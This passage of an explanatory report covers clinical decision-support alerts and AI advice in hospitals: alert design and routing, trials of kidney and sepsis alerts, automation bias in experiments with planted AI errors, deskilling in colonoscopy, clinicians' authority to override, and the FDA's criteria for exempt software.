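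Hussain and colleagues compared designs using only the 22 studies that had searched charts. Prescribers accepted 38.7 percent of the advice in the 15 studies of pop-ups, and 61.6 percent in the seven studies of other methods (p = 0.026). Four of those seven sent the alert to a pharmacist, who could then advise the prescriber. Two used fax or mail, and in one, prescribers started the check themselves. Sorting pop-ups by severity, adding shortcuts for common corrections and requiring a reason for an override did not appear to raise acceptance.

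Pharmacists may have done better because they were polite, because doctors were used to consulting them about drugs, or because they filtered out irrelevant alerts. Filtering would raise the acceptance rate without necessarily changing more prescriptions. Suppose doctors receive 100 alerts directly and change 25 prescriptions. If a pharmacist receives the same 100 alerts, passes on 40 and persuades doctors to change 25 prescriptions, the acceptance rate rises from 25 to 63 percent, but the number of changes stays the same. The doctors still benefit from 60 fewer interruptions, though the work takes up the pharmacist's time.

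The comparison is also small, and several of the pharmacist studies were about antibiotics or doses for patients with weak kidneys. Doctors might be especially willing to take advice on these subjects. In Strom's trial, a pharmacist's call led to far fewer desired responses than the alert, but the ten-minute limit makes that result hard to interpret.

Who should receive a deterioration warning depends on what should happen next. The nurse can repeat the readings and check for a loose sensor, while only the physician can order antibiotics. Each might leave the response to the other, so the hospital could send the warning to the nurse first, and then to the physician if the repeat readings are still abnormal or nobody has responded within 15 minutes. If the score is very high, the warning could go straight to the physician.

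When an alert appears matters as much as who receives it. The junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart. One explained, "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal", which was not to update the patient's resuscitation status. The same doctor would have welcomed an alert that all the blood tests ordered were back, because keeping track of them took so much attention. An alert when a doctor selects a drug leaves time to choose another. An alert when she signs the prescription can take the dose into account, but she then has to redo work she thought was finished.

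### One warning on two screens

The message about the man with the failed epidural could take either of these forms. Both screens use the same score and threshold.

| | Poor screen | Better screen |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | "WARNING: PATIENT AT HIGH RISK" | "31% risk of deterioration within 12 hours" |
| Data | None | "2:10 a.m.: pulse 112, breathing 24, temperature 38.1 °C" |
| Uncertainty | None | "Of 100 patients with this score, about 69 do not deteriorate" |
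| Missing information | None | "Score does not include pain or epidural. No lactate result." |
| Actions | One button for all sepsis orders | Separate choices for repeat readings, cultures, lactate and antibiotics, none selected in advance |
| Ways to decline | "Not applicable" or "Other" | "Another cause found", "Already treating", "Reading is wrong", "Wrong recipient" or "Will reassess at…" |

The better screen lets the physician compare the pulse it displays with the pulse at the bedside. It also shows her that the model has no information about the epidural before she decides how much weight to give the score. Alruwaili and colleagues likewise recommend displaying the reason for an alert and the data that triggered it, though whether explanations prevent errors is a separate question.

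The screen should include the 69 patients who do not deteriorate, because a physician who sees only "high risk" may assume the risk is much higher than it is. If the model is poorly calibrated at her hospital, the screen could instead report what happened to past patients with scores in the same range. Colours can show urgency at a glance. AI Consult, a tool for clinics in Kenya, uses traffic-light colours for its comments on clinicians' notes. But if a 26 percent risk and a 39 percent risk are both amber, the physician cannot tell them apart by colour.

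The hospital would also learn very little from the poor screen's two reasons for declining. By contrast, "Reading is wrong" points to a sensor or typing error, "Wrong recipient" points to a routing problem, and "Already treating" points to an alert that came too late to help. "Will reassess" is useful only if the system records a time and someone follows up. Hussain and colleagues cite research in which reviewers found evidence of monitoring in only 36 percent of cases where the prescriber had promised it. At the hospital in Medina, physicians made such a promise in a third of overrides. If they followed through equally often, only about an eighth of all overrides would have led to monitoring.

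More text also takes longer to read, and a physician who sees 20 such screens a night may stop reading them. The headline and the readings could fit within a card's 140-character summary, with the rest one click away. That would make the warning quicker to read but hide the note about the epidural from anyone who did not click.

### Changing care without improving outcomes

Researchers have run many trials of alerts, but few of the published reports describe how the alerts fitted into clinicians' work. In a preprint not yet peer reviewed, *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)*, Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024) examined 106 randomized trials of decision support in EHRs. Alerts featured in 96 of the trials, and 80 of those alerts interrupted the user. Nineteen of the 80 included a "hard stop", but the review used that term for any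 alert that users had to interact with before continuing, so some may not have blocked anything.

Only 14 of the trials measured alert fatigue or asked users about it, and only six mentioned whether other decision support was in use at the same site. A new alert might do well in a hospital with few others and fail in one where doctors already close 50 a day, but readers of most of these trials could not tell which kind of hospital the trial took place in. No trial reported whether the alert appeared while the clinician was doing the task it concerned.

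Sixty-five of the 106 trials reported success on their main outcome. But 60 of the 106 measured only what clinicians did, such as how often they ordered a test, and not how patients fared.

A trial of kidney alerts illustrates why the difference is important. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested a pop-up in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System, four of them teaching hospitals. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often miss. The alert followed a fixed rule based on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the pop-up came with a set of orders for kidney imaging and for blood and urine tests.

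The alert software randomized the 6,030 patients, according to the trial's dataset, *Randomized trial of AKI alerts in hospitalized patients* (2020). Within 14 days, 21.3 percent of the patients in the alert group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9 percent of those receiving usual care. An NHS summary gives the relative risk as 1.02 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.93 to 1.13). Clinicians who saw the alert changed their care slightly, ordering more urine tests and intravenous fluids, and measuring creatinine and documenting the kidney injury more often.

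In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6 percent of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6 percent of those without an alert, Physician's Weekly reports. Wilson suggested that doctors might have given too much fluid or been distracted, but told Medical Xpress that "we don't have one clear culprit to explain the bad outcomes". Chance could have exaggerated the difference, because it comes from only two hospitals in a trial that found no difference overall. It is still serious enough that hospitals should count deaths before assuming that an alert is harmless.

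Because the trial randomized patients, the same physician might treat some with alerts and some without. If physicians learned from the alerts to check creatinine more carefully, patients without alerts would have benefited too, which could have hidden a benefit of the alerts. But this spillover would not explain the higher mortality in the non-teaching hospitals.

Later evidence is somewhat more favourable. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies covering 41,837 patients and found no association between kidney alerts and lower mortality. But the alerts were associated with less progression of kidney injury, less later use of certain painkillers that can damage the kidneys, and more dialysis. More dialysis could mean that doctors treated patients sooner or that they treated some who did not need it.

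### Faster responses to a sepsis alert

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) uses machine learning to warn of sepsis. Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Medicine*, followed its use in five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. They analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had identified before anyone started antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had lower in-hospital mortality than the others, after adjustment for how they presented and how ill they were. Medical Xpress (2022) reports an adjusted reduction of 4.5 percentage points among patients whom the system had also flagged as high risk. Several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health or Basilea.

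Nobody randomly assigned patients to a fast or slow confirmation. A clinician might confirm quickly because the ward was well staffed or the signs of sepsis were obvious, and either could improve a patient's chances even without the alert. The clinician might respond slowly to a patient with another severe illness that made the sepsis harder to see. Adjustment can remove some of these differences, but only those the records capture.

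Every patient in the analysis had an alert, so the comparison concerns how quickly clinicians responded and cannot show how the same patients would have fared without TREWS.

### Separating the format from everything else

The studies differ in almost every respect besides format, so these results are a poor basis for ranking the formats, with the sepsis alert first and the hard stop last.

| | Warfarin trial | Kidney-injury trial | TREWS study |
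|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the alert | Two drug names | A rise in creatinine | A machine-learning model |
| What the clinician had to do | Stop an order or justify it | Respond to a pop-up with suggested tests | Evaluate and confirm possible sepsis |
| Comparison | Alert or pharmacist's call, randomized by clinician | Alert or no alert, randomized by patient | Prompt confirmation or not, without randomization |
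| Main outcome | Not reordering within ten minutes | Worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death | Death in hospital |
| Result | Fewer reorders, but four treatment problems | No overall difference | Lower mortality after prompt confirmation |

In sepsis, a faster response could plausibly save lives. The kidney alert flagged a problem that can have many causes, and it mainly offered orders for tests. So TREWS patients might still have done better even if TREWS had used the kidney trial's pop-up. Warnings can also draw on different data. In the CONCERN trial, published by Rossetti and colleagues in 2025, they came from nursing records. Staffing may matter as much as these differences, since a non-teaching hospital may have fewer doctors on the ward at night to judge whether a patient needs more fluid.

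The warfarin trial established that a forceful format can both change prescribing and delay necessary treatment. The kidney trial showed that an interruption can change care without helping patients overall. Neither trial can show how a quieter version of the same alert would have performed.

A fairer test gives clinicians the same advice in two designs. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* compared an enhanced alert with a commercial one, both recommending beta blockers for a type of heart failure. The researchers interviewed 21 clinicians. Six of the 15 who had received the enhanced alert remembered it, but none of the six who had received the commercial alert did. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, the enhanced alert scored 65.7 and the commercial one 53.4. Clinicians who preferred the enhanced alert found its purpose easier to grasp. Five preferred the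 commercial alert, two because it was brief and two because they could dismiss it.

The scores are only a rough guide because they come from so few interviews. Several features also changed at once, so the scores cannot show which one helped. Clinicians may also like a screen that does not improve their decisions. A hospital could learn more by sending the same warnings at the same threshold to all its wards and randomly assigning each ward to one of two screens. Reviewers who did not know which screen a ward used could then judge from the charts whether staff had acted on the true alerts, how long staff took to act, and whether any patient received unnecessary treatment.

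## Whether clinicians catch the AI's mistakes

Even a clearly displayed warning that reaches the right person in time can be wrong, and human oversight then depends on whether the clinician notices. Researchers test how often clinicians notice by deliberately giving them wrong advice and counting how many accept it.

### Errors of commission and omission

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. A clinician makes an error of commission by following wrong advice from the AI. The night physician would do this if she gave antibiotics because a message recommended them, even though the chart showed another cause for the fever. An error of omission is a failure to act because the AI gave no alert, as when she overlooks a patient's laboured breathing because his score has stayed below the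 threshold.

Clinicians also make mistakes without AI, so an experiment has to estimate how many they would have made anyway. For example, it could have 100 radiologists read two head scans unaided and another 100 read the same scans with an AI tool that is wrong about both.

| | Unaided | With wrong AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bleed, but the AI marks one: readers who report a bleed | 5 | 25 | 20 (commission) |
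| Small bleed, but the AI marks nothing: readers who miss it | 20 | 35 | 15 (omission) |

Only the differences between clinicians' results with and without the AI measure automation bias. Twenty radiologists missed the bleed unaided, so attributing all 35 missed bleeds to the AI would more than double its estimated effect.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews image-reading experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. The problem is older than current AI. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings in which clinicians accepted an incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10 percent, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

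Automation bias is hard to remove because trusting AI also has benefits. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health care professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice made accuracy lower than it was without AI. The tenfold figure is presumably an odds ratio, since a probability above 10 percent cannot rise tenfold. Junior trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong advice more often, and people deferred more when advice was harder to verify. Heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure also make automation bias more likely, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*.

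### Faulty advice from a language model

A language model can present a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of this risk, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with conventional resources, and could also consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they chose. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

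| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The scores cover all six cases, including three with sound advice, so they understate the effect of the errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the faulty cases would be about 28 points. Only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read a faulty recommendation may have been larger.

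But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty recommendations misled physicians or only failed to give them the help that others got from correct ones. If unaided physicians would also have scored 73 percent, the planted errors did no net harm. Jabbour and colleagues' later experiment on respiratory failure is better evidence of harm, because clinicians there did worse with wrong predictions than with no AI.

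Neither experiment shows how often clinicians would miss errors in daily work. Clinicians have less reason to check an AI tool that errs in 1 case out of 50 than one that is wrong half the time, so real errors could be harder to catch than planted ones. But physicians may take more care with a patient than with a written case, and they can often learn more by asking the patient another question.

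A few studies have tested AI in conditions closer to clinical practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested suggestions that appeared while physicians were talking to a simulated patient, and also reports a sign of overreliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports more reassuring results from a trial in live care. The researchers compared the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot with those of other physicians. A classifier barely did better than chance at telling them apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

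This is evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. It is weaker evidence on whether they caught its errors, because a few copied mistakes among many ordinary notes would hardly help a classifier, and physicians who ignored the chatbot would also have written ordinary notes.

### Checking drafted replies to patients

When AI drafts a reply to a patient's message, the clinician has to find any errors in a ready-to-send text. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies, some of which contained errors. They often missed the errors and sent some of the faulty drafts unedited.

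Reports from live use seem to contradict this. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, including pilots inside hospital record systems, mostly Epic's. Clinicians in the pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used.

The two findings are compatible, because an edit doesn't prove that the clinician checked the facts. Suppose a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her back, and the drafted answer is yes. Her physician shortens the draft, adds a friendly greeting and sends it without opening the medication list, which shows that she takes warfarin. A log that counts changed words would record this as a thorough review. To measure oversight, a hospital would have to compare a sample of sent replies with the patients' charts.

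Checking drafts properly also takes some of the time that AI drafting was meant to save. The AI drafts in the review were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, and objective time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. A clinician reading a polite, well-organized draft may not think about the patient's drugs, as they would have to when writing "No, because of your warfarin" from scratch.

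### Explanations and signs of uncertainty

In 2023, before their work on selective prediction, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explaining an AI's predictions helps clinicians spot the wrong ones. They showed clinicians predictions from image models that they had deliberately biased, and gave some of them an explanation of what had influenced the model. The biased predictions made clinicians less accurate, and the explanations did not reliably protect them. *Cognitive reshaping* likewise concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong advice.

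An explanation helps only if it gives the clinician something to check. A coloured patch over the lower left lung shows where the model found its evidence, but not whether the shadow there is pneumonia or fluid. "Lactate 4.1 at 1:30 a.m." is better because she can look up the result. Language models can produce long explanations, but a plausible argument for a wrong diagnosis may be more likely to persuade clinicians than to alert them to the error. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares several explanation formats. According to the paper, most research has scored the models' diagnoses and neglected how their explanations affect physicians. Longer explanations also add reading time to every case, even if only a few contain errors.

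Clinicians can better judge which cases to check closely when software shows how uncertain it is. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) gives the example of a bone marrow cell that a model rates 52 percent likely to be a plasma cell and 48 percent likely to be something else. Software that displays only "plasma cell" hides how close the decision was. This matters because the count of plasma cells helps determine whether a patient has a type of blood cancer. The percentages are useful only if they are well calibrated, and Gitau notes that modern image models tend to be overconfident.

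A language model's text does not come with such a percentage, so another trial used other models to produce one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomized 72 physicians trained in AI. All worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

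This result is the most direct evidence for any of the remedies, since it comes from a randomized trial with known errors. The coloured light also adds little work for physicians, who can read it at a glance, though the hospital has to run three more models on every case. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case-by-case rating together, so it is unclear which one helped.

The method may also look better than it is because it was tested on errors that people had planted, which three independent models had a good chance of spotting. Errors that ChatGPT makes on its own may come from gaps or biases in training data that other models share. All three models might then agree with the wrong answer, and the physician would see a green light beside it, which could leave her worse off than having no light at all. A hospital could estimate this risk by collecting the tool's real errors from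 its own charts and counting how many got a green light.

### Who gives an opinion first

Clinicians who write down their own view before seeing the AI's can compare the two. If they see the AI's answer first, it may act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. From December 2024 to January 2025, 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to complete up to six written cases based on real patients.

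The AI was a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working with a clinician. In one group, physicians saw its analysis before giving their own. In the other, they answered first using conventional resources such as PubMed, pasted their answers into the system, and then kept or revised them. In both groups, the system could summarize where the clinician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

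| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physician with conventional resources | 75% | not compared |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then physician | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | not compared |

Physicians scored higher with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion first or second, and the difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95 percent confidence interval, 1.1 to 16).

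This trial had too few AI errors to show whether physicians should record their own view first, although its result appears to count against doing so. An independent first opinion should help most when the AI is wrong, but the researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored higher than unaided physicians. When advice is usually better than one's own judgement, anchoring on it raises the average score. Comparing both orders on cases with planted errors would be a fairer test.

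The AI could also anchor on the physician's diagnoses. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group and found that the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when the physician went first, but in 3 percent when the AI did. The physician's answers seemed to influence the model even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard them. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little information and may give false reassurance. Developers could avoid this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, and showing the result only after the physician has answered.

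Physicians took 57 seconds longer per case when they gave their opinion before the AI did, a difference that could have been due to chance. The difference rose to 92 seconds, and became statistically significant, when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. At 92 seconds a case, 20 cases would take about half an hour longer. Using the AI is unlikely to make up for this time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled three studies that measured time and found no overall saving. A hospital might therefore ask physicians to record a first opinion only before decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a biopsy or a course of chemotherapy.

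The summary of disagreements itself helps clinicians catch mistakes, because it directs their attention to the points where either they or the AI must be wrong. Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's input improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 of 146 cases after reviewing it, and did worse in 12. No group reviewed its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

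Everett and colleagues credit the design for much of the benefit. An earlier trial had used the same cases with an ordinary version of GPT-4, and according to Sánchez, physicians with access to it scored 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without. But 32 percent of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 percent in the later one, so experience may explain part of the difference between the trials' results. Both groups in the later trial could see the summary, so its separate effect and the time it takes remain unknown. The system failed to display the summary in a tenth of the cases where the physician went first.

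A hospital could also require a written reason whenever the physician and the AI disagree. If only physicians who reject the advice have to write one, agreeing is quicker, so the requirement may increase automation bias. Requiring a reason whenever a physician changes her first answer would mean that switching to the AI's answer also takes some effort. Neither rule would help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, because there would be no disagreement to explain.

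### Training with faulty cases

The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and still lost points because of planted errors. The course may have helped, but no untrained physicians took part for comparison. At a hospital with 300 physicians, the same course would take 6,000 hours of their time.

Physicians might learn more from practicing on cases where the AI is wrong than from lectures about its errors. They would review AI advice on cases with known answers, then learn which errors they had missed. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a similar pilot, in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a chatbot in a purpose-built application. According to the paper, evidence on automation bias at this stage of training is still limited.

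If every training exercise contains an AI error, students may learn to distrust all advice and then reject correct warnings on the ward. Mixing correct and incorrect advice would let teachers count both the errors students accept and the correct advice they reject. The exercises would need updating when the model changes, because a new version may make different mistakes.

### Whether skills fade

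Every remedy assumes that the clinician could have found the right answer herself. If she loses practice while AI does the work, she may become less able to check that work. Gitau raises this concern about pathologists who hand routine slides over to AI and gradually see less of the normal variation they need to see to recognize an error.

The evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the video during the examination. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Sánchez cites a randomized trial in which AI raised the rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. But Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that the rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after doctors began using AI routinely.

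That is a relative drop of about a fifth, but the study was observational and compared two periods. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or a heavier workload may have left doctors less time for each examination. Sánchez classes findings from such before-and-after studies as signals that need further testing, and concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

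*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later test. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after AI was removed. The study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not require a laboratory to identify the tissue.

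| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After it was removed, neither they nor the more experienced doctors differed significantly from their starting levels. The less experienced group's average detection rate in the last phase, 36.3 percent, was raised because three doctors with low rates performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each. The group's apparent gain over its starting level almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for who performed each examination.

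Pedersen and colleagues therefore found neither deskilling nor learning, but their results are compatible with a modest loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. That is nearly as large in percentage points as the drop Budzyń and colleagues reported, though on a different measure. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than before, so they may never have relied on it much. The study also had no control group, because every doctor went through the phases in the same order.

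Training with AI might help beginners learn colonoscopy. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better-quality colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result.

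Before this question is settled, a hospital could schedule some examinations without AI and track each doctor's detection rate in them. Patients in those examinations would lose whatever benefit the AI brings, so the hospital would have to keep the number small, which would make a gradual decline hard to see.

### Clinicians as the final safeguard

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *The BMJ* that clinicians cannot be the final guarantee of an AI system's safety. Developers and regulators have borrowed the idea of a human in the loop from engineering, and it lets them introduce AI quickly while doctors bear responsibility for its errors. This assumes that clinicians who are already at the limit of their time and attention can care for patients and reliably detect the mistakes of complex software. Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly write that review often becomes cursory approval.

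The experiments support much of this. The physicians in Pakistan still accepted enough wrong advice to lower their scores, even though they had recent training, more than 12 minutes for each case and no patients waiting, which are better conditions than a ward at night usually offers.

epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of a *JAMA* article, raises the possibility that physicians' supervision sometimes makes care less accurate, because physicians are unreliable judges of when to trust a model. In *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, an article for a medical defence organisation, Rattan (2025) expects this risk to grow as AI improves.

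Simple arithmetic shows why it might. Let e be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the clinician corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. Review improves accuracy only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose a clinician corrects 40 percent of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 5 percent of its correct outputs. If the AI is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, she corrects 80 errors and introduces 40, so her review helps. If a better model is wrong in only 100 cases, she corrects 40 errors and introduces 45. Her review now adds slightly more errors than it removes, even though she is as accurate as before. This calculation counts all errors equally, and her review could still be worthwhile if the 40 errors she corrects include the most dangerous ones.

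Everett and colleagues used GPT-4, the Pakistani trial used GPT-4o, and Qazi and colleagues used ChatGPT-5.1. Developers have since released more capable models, which would probably score higher alone and make fewer errors for clinicians to catch. The trials with planted errors may stay relevant for longer, because researchers set the error rate and measured how people responded. But if newer models' remaining errors are subtler, clinicians may catch a smaller share than these trials suggest.

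The strongest reply to the critics is that c and w depend on what the clinician knows. In a written case, she and the AI read the same text, so they can differ only in how well they reason about it. At the bedside, she has information the model lacks. The physician who examined the man with the failed epidural could correct his score even if she was no better than the model at predicting deterioration, because she knew he was in pain. If such information let a clinician correct 70 percent of errors and wrongly change only 2 percent of correct outputs, her review of the better model would remove 70 errors and add 18.

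Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases left out history-taking, physical examination and the choice of tests. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can outperform physicians who use it on complex reasoning tasks, but points out that such studies do not reflect the breadth or depth of practice. Rattan also considers clinicians essential for now, to check AI output and to discuss uncertainty and consent with patients.

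In one exchange during Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI stated that a patient had a fever, and a physician objected that the case did not mention one. The recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual cutoff of 100.4 °F, and the AI withdrew the claim. Catching this error took a quick look at the original reading and no special knowledge of AI.

The reply is plausible, but few experiments have tested it by giving clinicians information that the AI did not have. It also applies to fewer cases than hospitals often assume. A physician can catch errors about a patient she examines, but she cannot examine everyone whose score stayed low, and a radiologist may have little to go on beyond the image the AI has already analysed. In those cases, safety depends more on how well the developer and the hospital have tested the tool.

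## Who may disagree with the AI, and at what cost

Noticing an error protects the patient only if the clinician can act against the AI's advice. Formal authority is the written right to do so, which may come from a hospital policy, a professional licence or an override button. Practical authority is the ability to use that right on an ordinary shift, and it depends on time, rank, staffing, performance targets and fear of blame.

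### A physician and a nurse with the same alert

Suppose the hospital attaches a protocol to the night ward's deterioration alert. Whenever a patient's score reaches 0.25, the nurse must draw blood for cultures and a lactate test within 15 minutes, unless a physician cancels the tests. An 80-year-old woman has just walked back from the bathroom. Her pulse is 108 and her score is 0.27. The nurse thinks the walk raised her pulse, and would rather let her rest for ten minutes and measure again.

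The nurse is in a harder position in nearly every respect than a senior physician who thought the same, who could write "repeat readings in ten minutes" and move on.

| | Senior physician | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | May cancel the tests | Must ask a physician to cancel them |
| Time | Can wait for the second reading | Has 15 minutes, including the time it takes to reach someone |
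| Rank | Colleagues will probably accept the decision | Has to persuade someone more senior |
| Staffing | Can ask the nurse to repeat the readings | Repeats them herself while looking after seven other patients |
| Targets | The missed test does not count against the physician | The missed test lowers the ward's compliance rate |
| Blame if the woman has sepsis | For a judgement that proved wrong | For breaking the protocol |

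The protocol also lets the nurse start tests without waiting for an order, which could save an hour for a patient who does have sepsis. However, it gives her less authority to withhold tests when she thinks they are unnecessary.

A compliance target can remove most of the discretion nurses have left. If 13 percent of alerts are true, as with the updated Epic model at Michigan, 87 of every 100 concern patients without sepsis. A ward that meets a 95 percent target can skip the tests for at most five of those 100 alerts, so at least 82 of the 87 patients will have blood drawn whatever the nurses think. Testing them may be justified as a way to find the 13 patients who do have sepsis.

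Staff also need authority to disagree with the AI when it has not raised an alert. A nurse may be worried about a patient whose score is only 0.12, and a physician who is used to coming when the alert sounds may ask why it hasn't. The nurse needs a rule that lets her call for help because she is worried, whatever the score.

Physicians can lose practical authority as well. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that buys a fast, accurate decision support tool and makes its physicians "controllers" who only approve or flag the output. Because reviewing takes less time than a full assessment, the clinic gives each physician more patients. The physicians keep the formal right to reject any suggestion, but most would probably accept them all because the larger caseload leaves no time to disagree.

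### The FDA's test of independent review

United States law addresses this problem through its definition of a medical device. Congress excluded decision support software from that definition if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support a health care professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

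To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, list the data it needs, and explain in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any missing or unexpected data. The agency also warns against information overload and suggests putting the most relevant facts first, with more detail available on request.

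Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The agency's examples of software that still counts as a device include an alarm for sepsis or stroke, and an alert for deterioration based on hourly pulse and oxygen readings. A drug interaction warning can be exempt if the prescriber can review its basis.

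The line between urgent and non-urgent is less clear for predictions. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. The same software would be a device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The guidance sets no general cutoff in hours, but the night ward's twelve-hour warning would almost certainly count as urgent.

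The FDA's earlier interpretation, published in 2022, drew criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency issued the revision on January 6, 2026, and replaced it on January 29 with a version that deleted two leftover references to time-critical decisions. Under the current policy, software may also offer a single recommendation without facing device rules, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A clinician who disagrees with it has to think of the alternative herself.

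The test decides how the FDA treats the software, but doesn't give anyone a right to override the software's advice. The FDA counts registered and licensed practical nurses as health care professionals, so a developer has to consider whether a nurse could review the advice. But the criteria concern what the software is intended to do, and a hospital can write a protocol that makes a blood test compulsory whenever the software recommends one. A nurse could then understand the basis of the recommendation and still have no authority to reject it.

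The rule on urgent software keeps such tools under the agency's oversight, on the grounds that a hurried clinician is a poor safeguard. This partly answers Price's objection that policy relies too much on individual clinicians, but it does not give a nurse who receives an alert from an authorized device at 2 a.m. any more time to question it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

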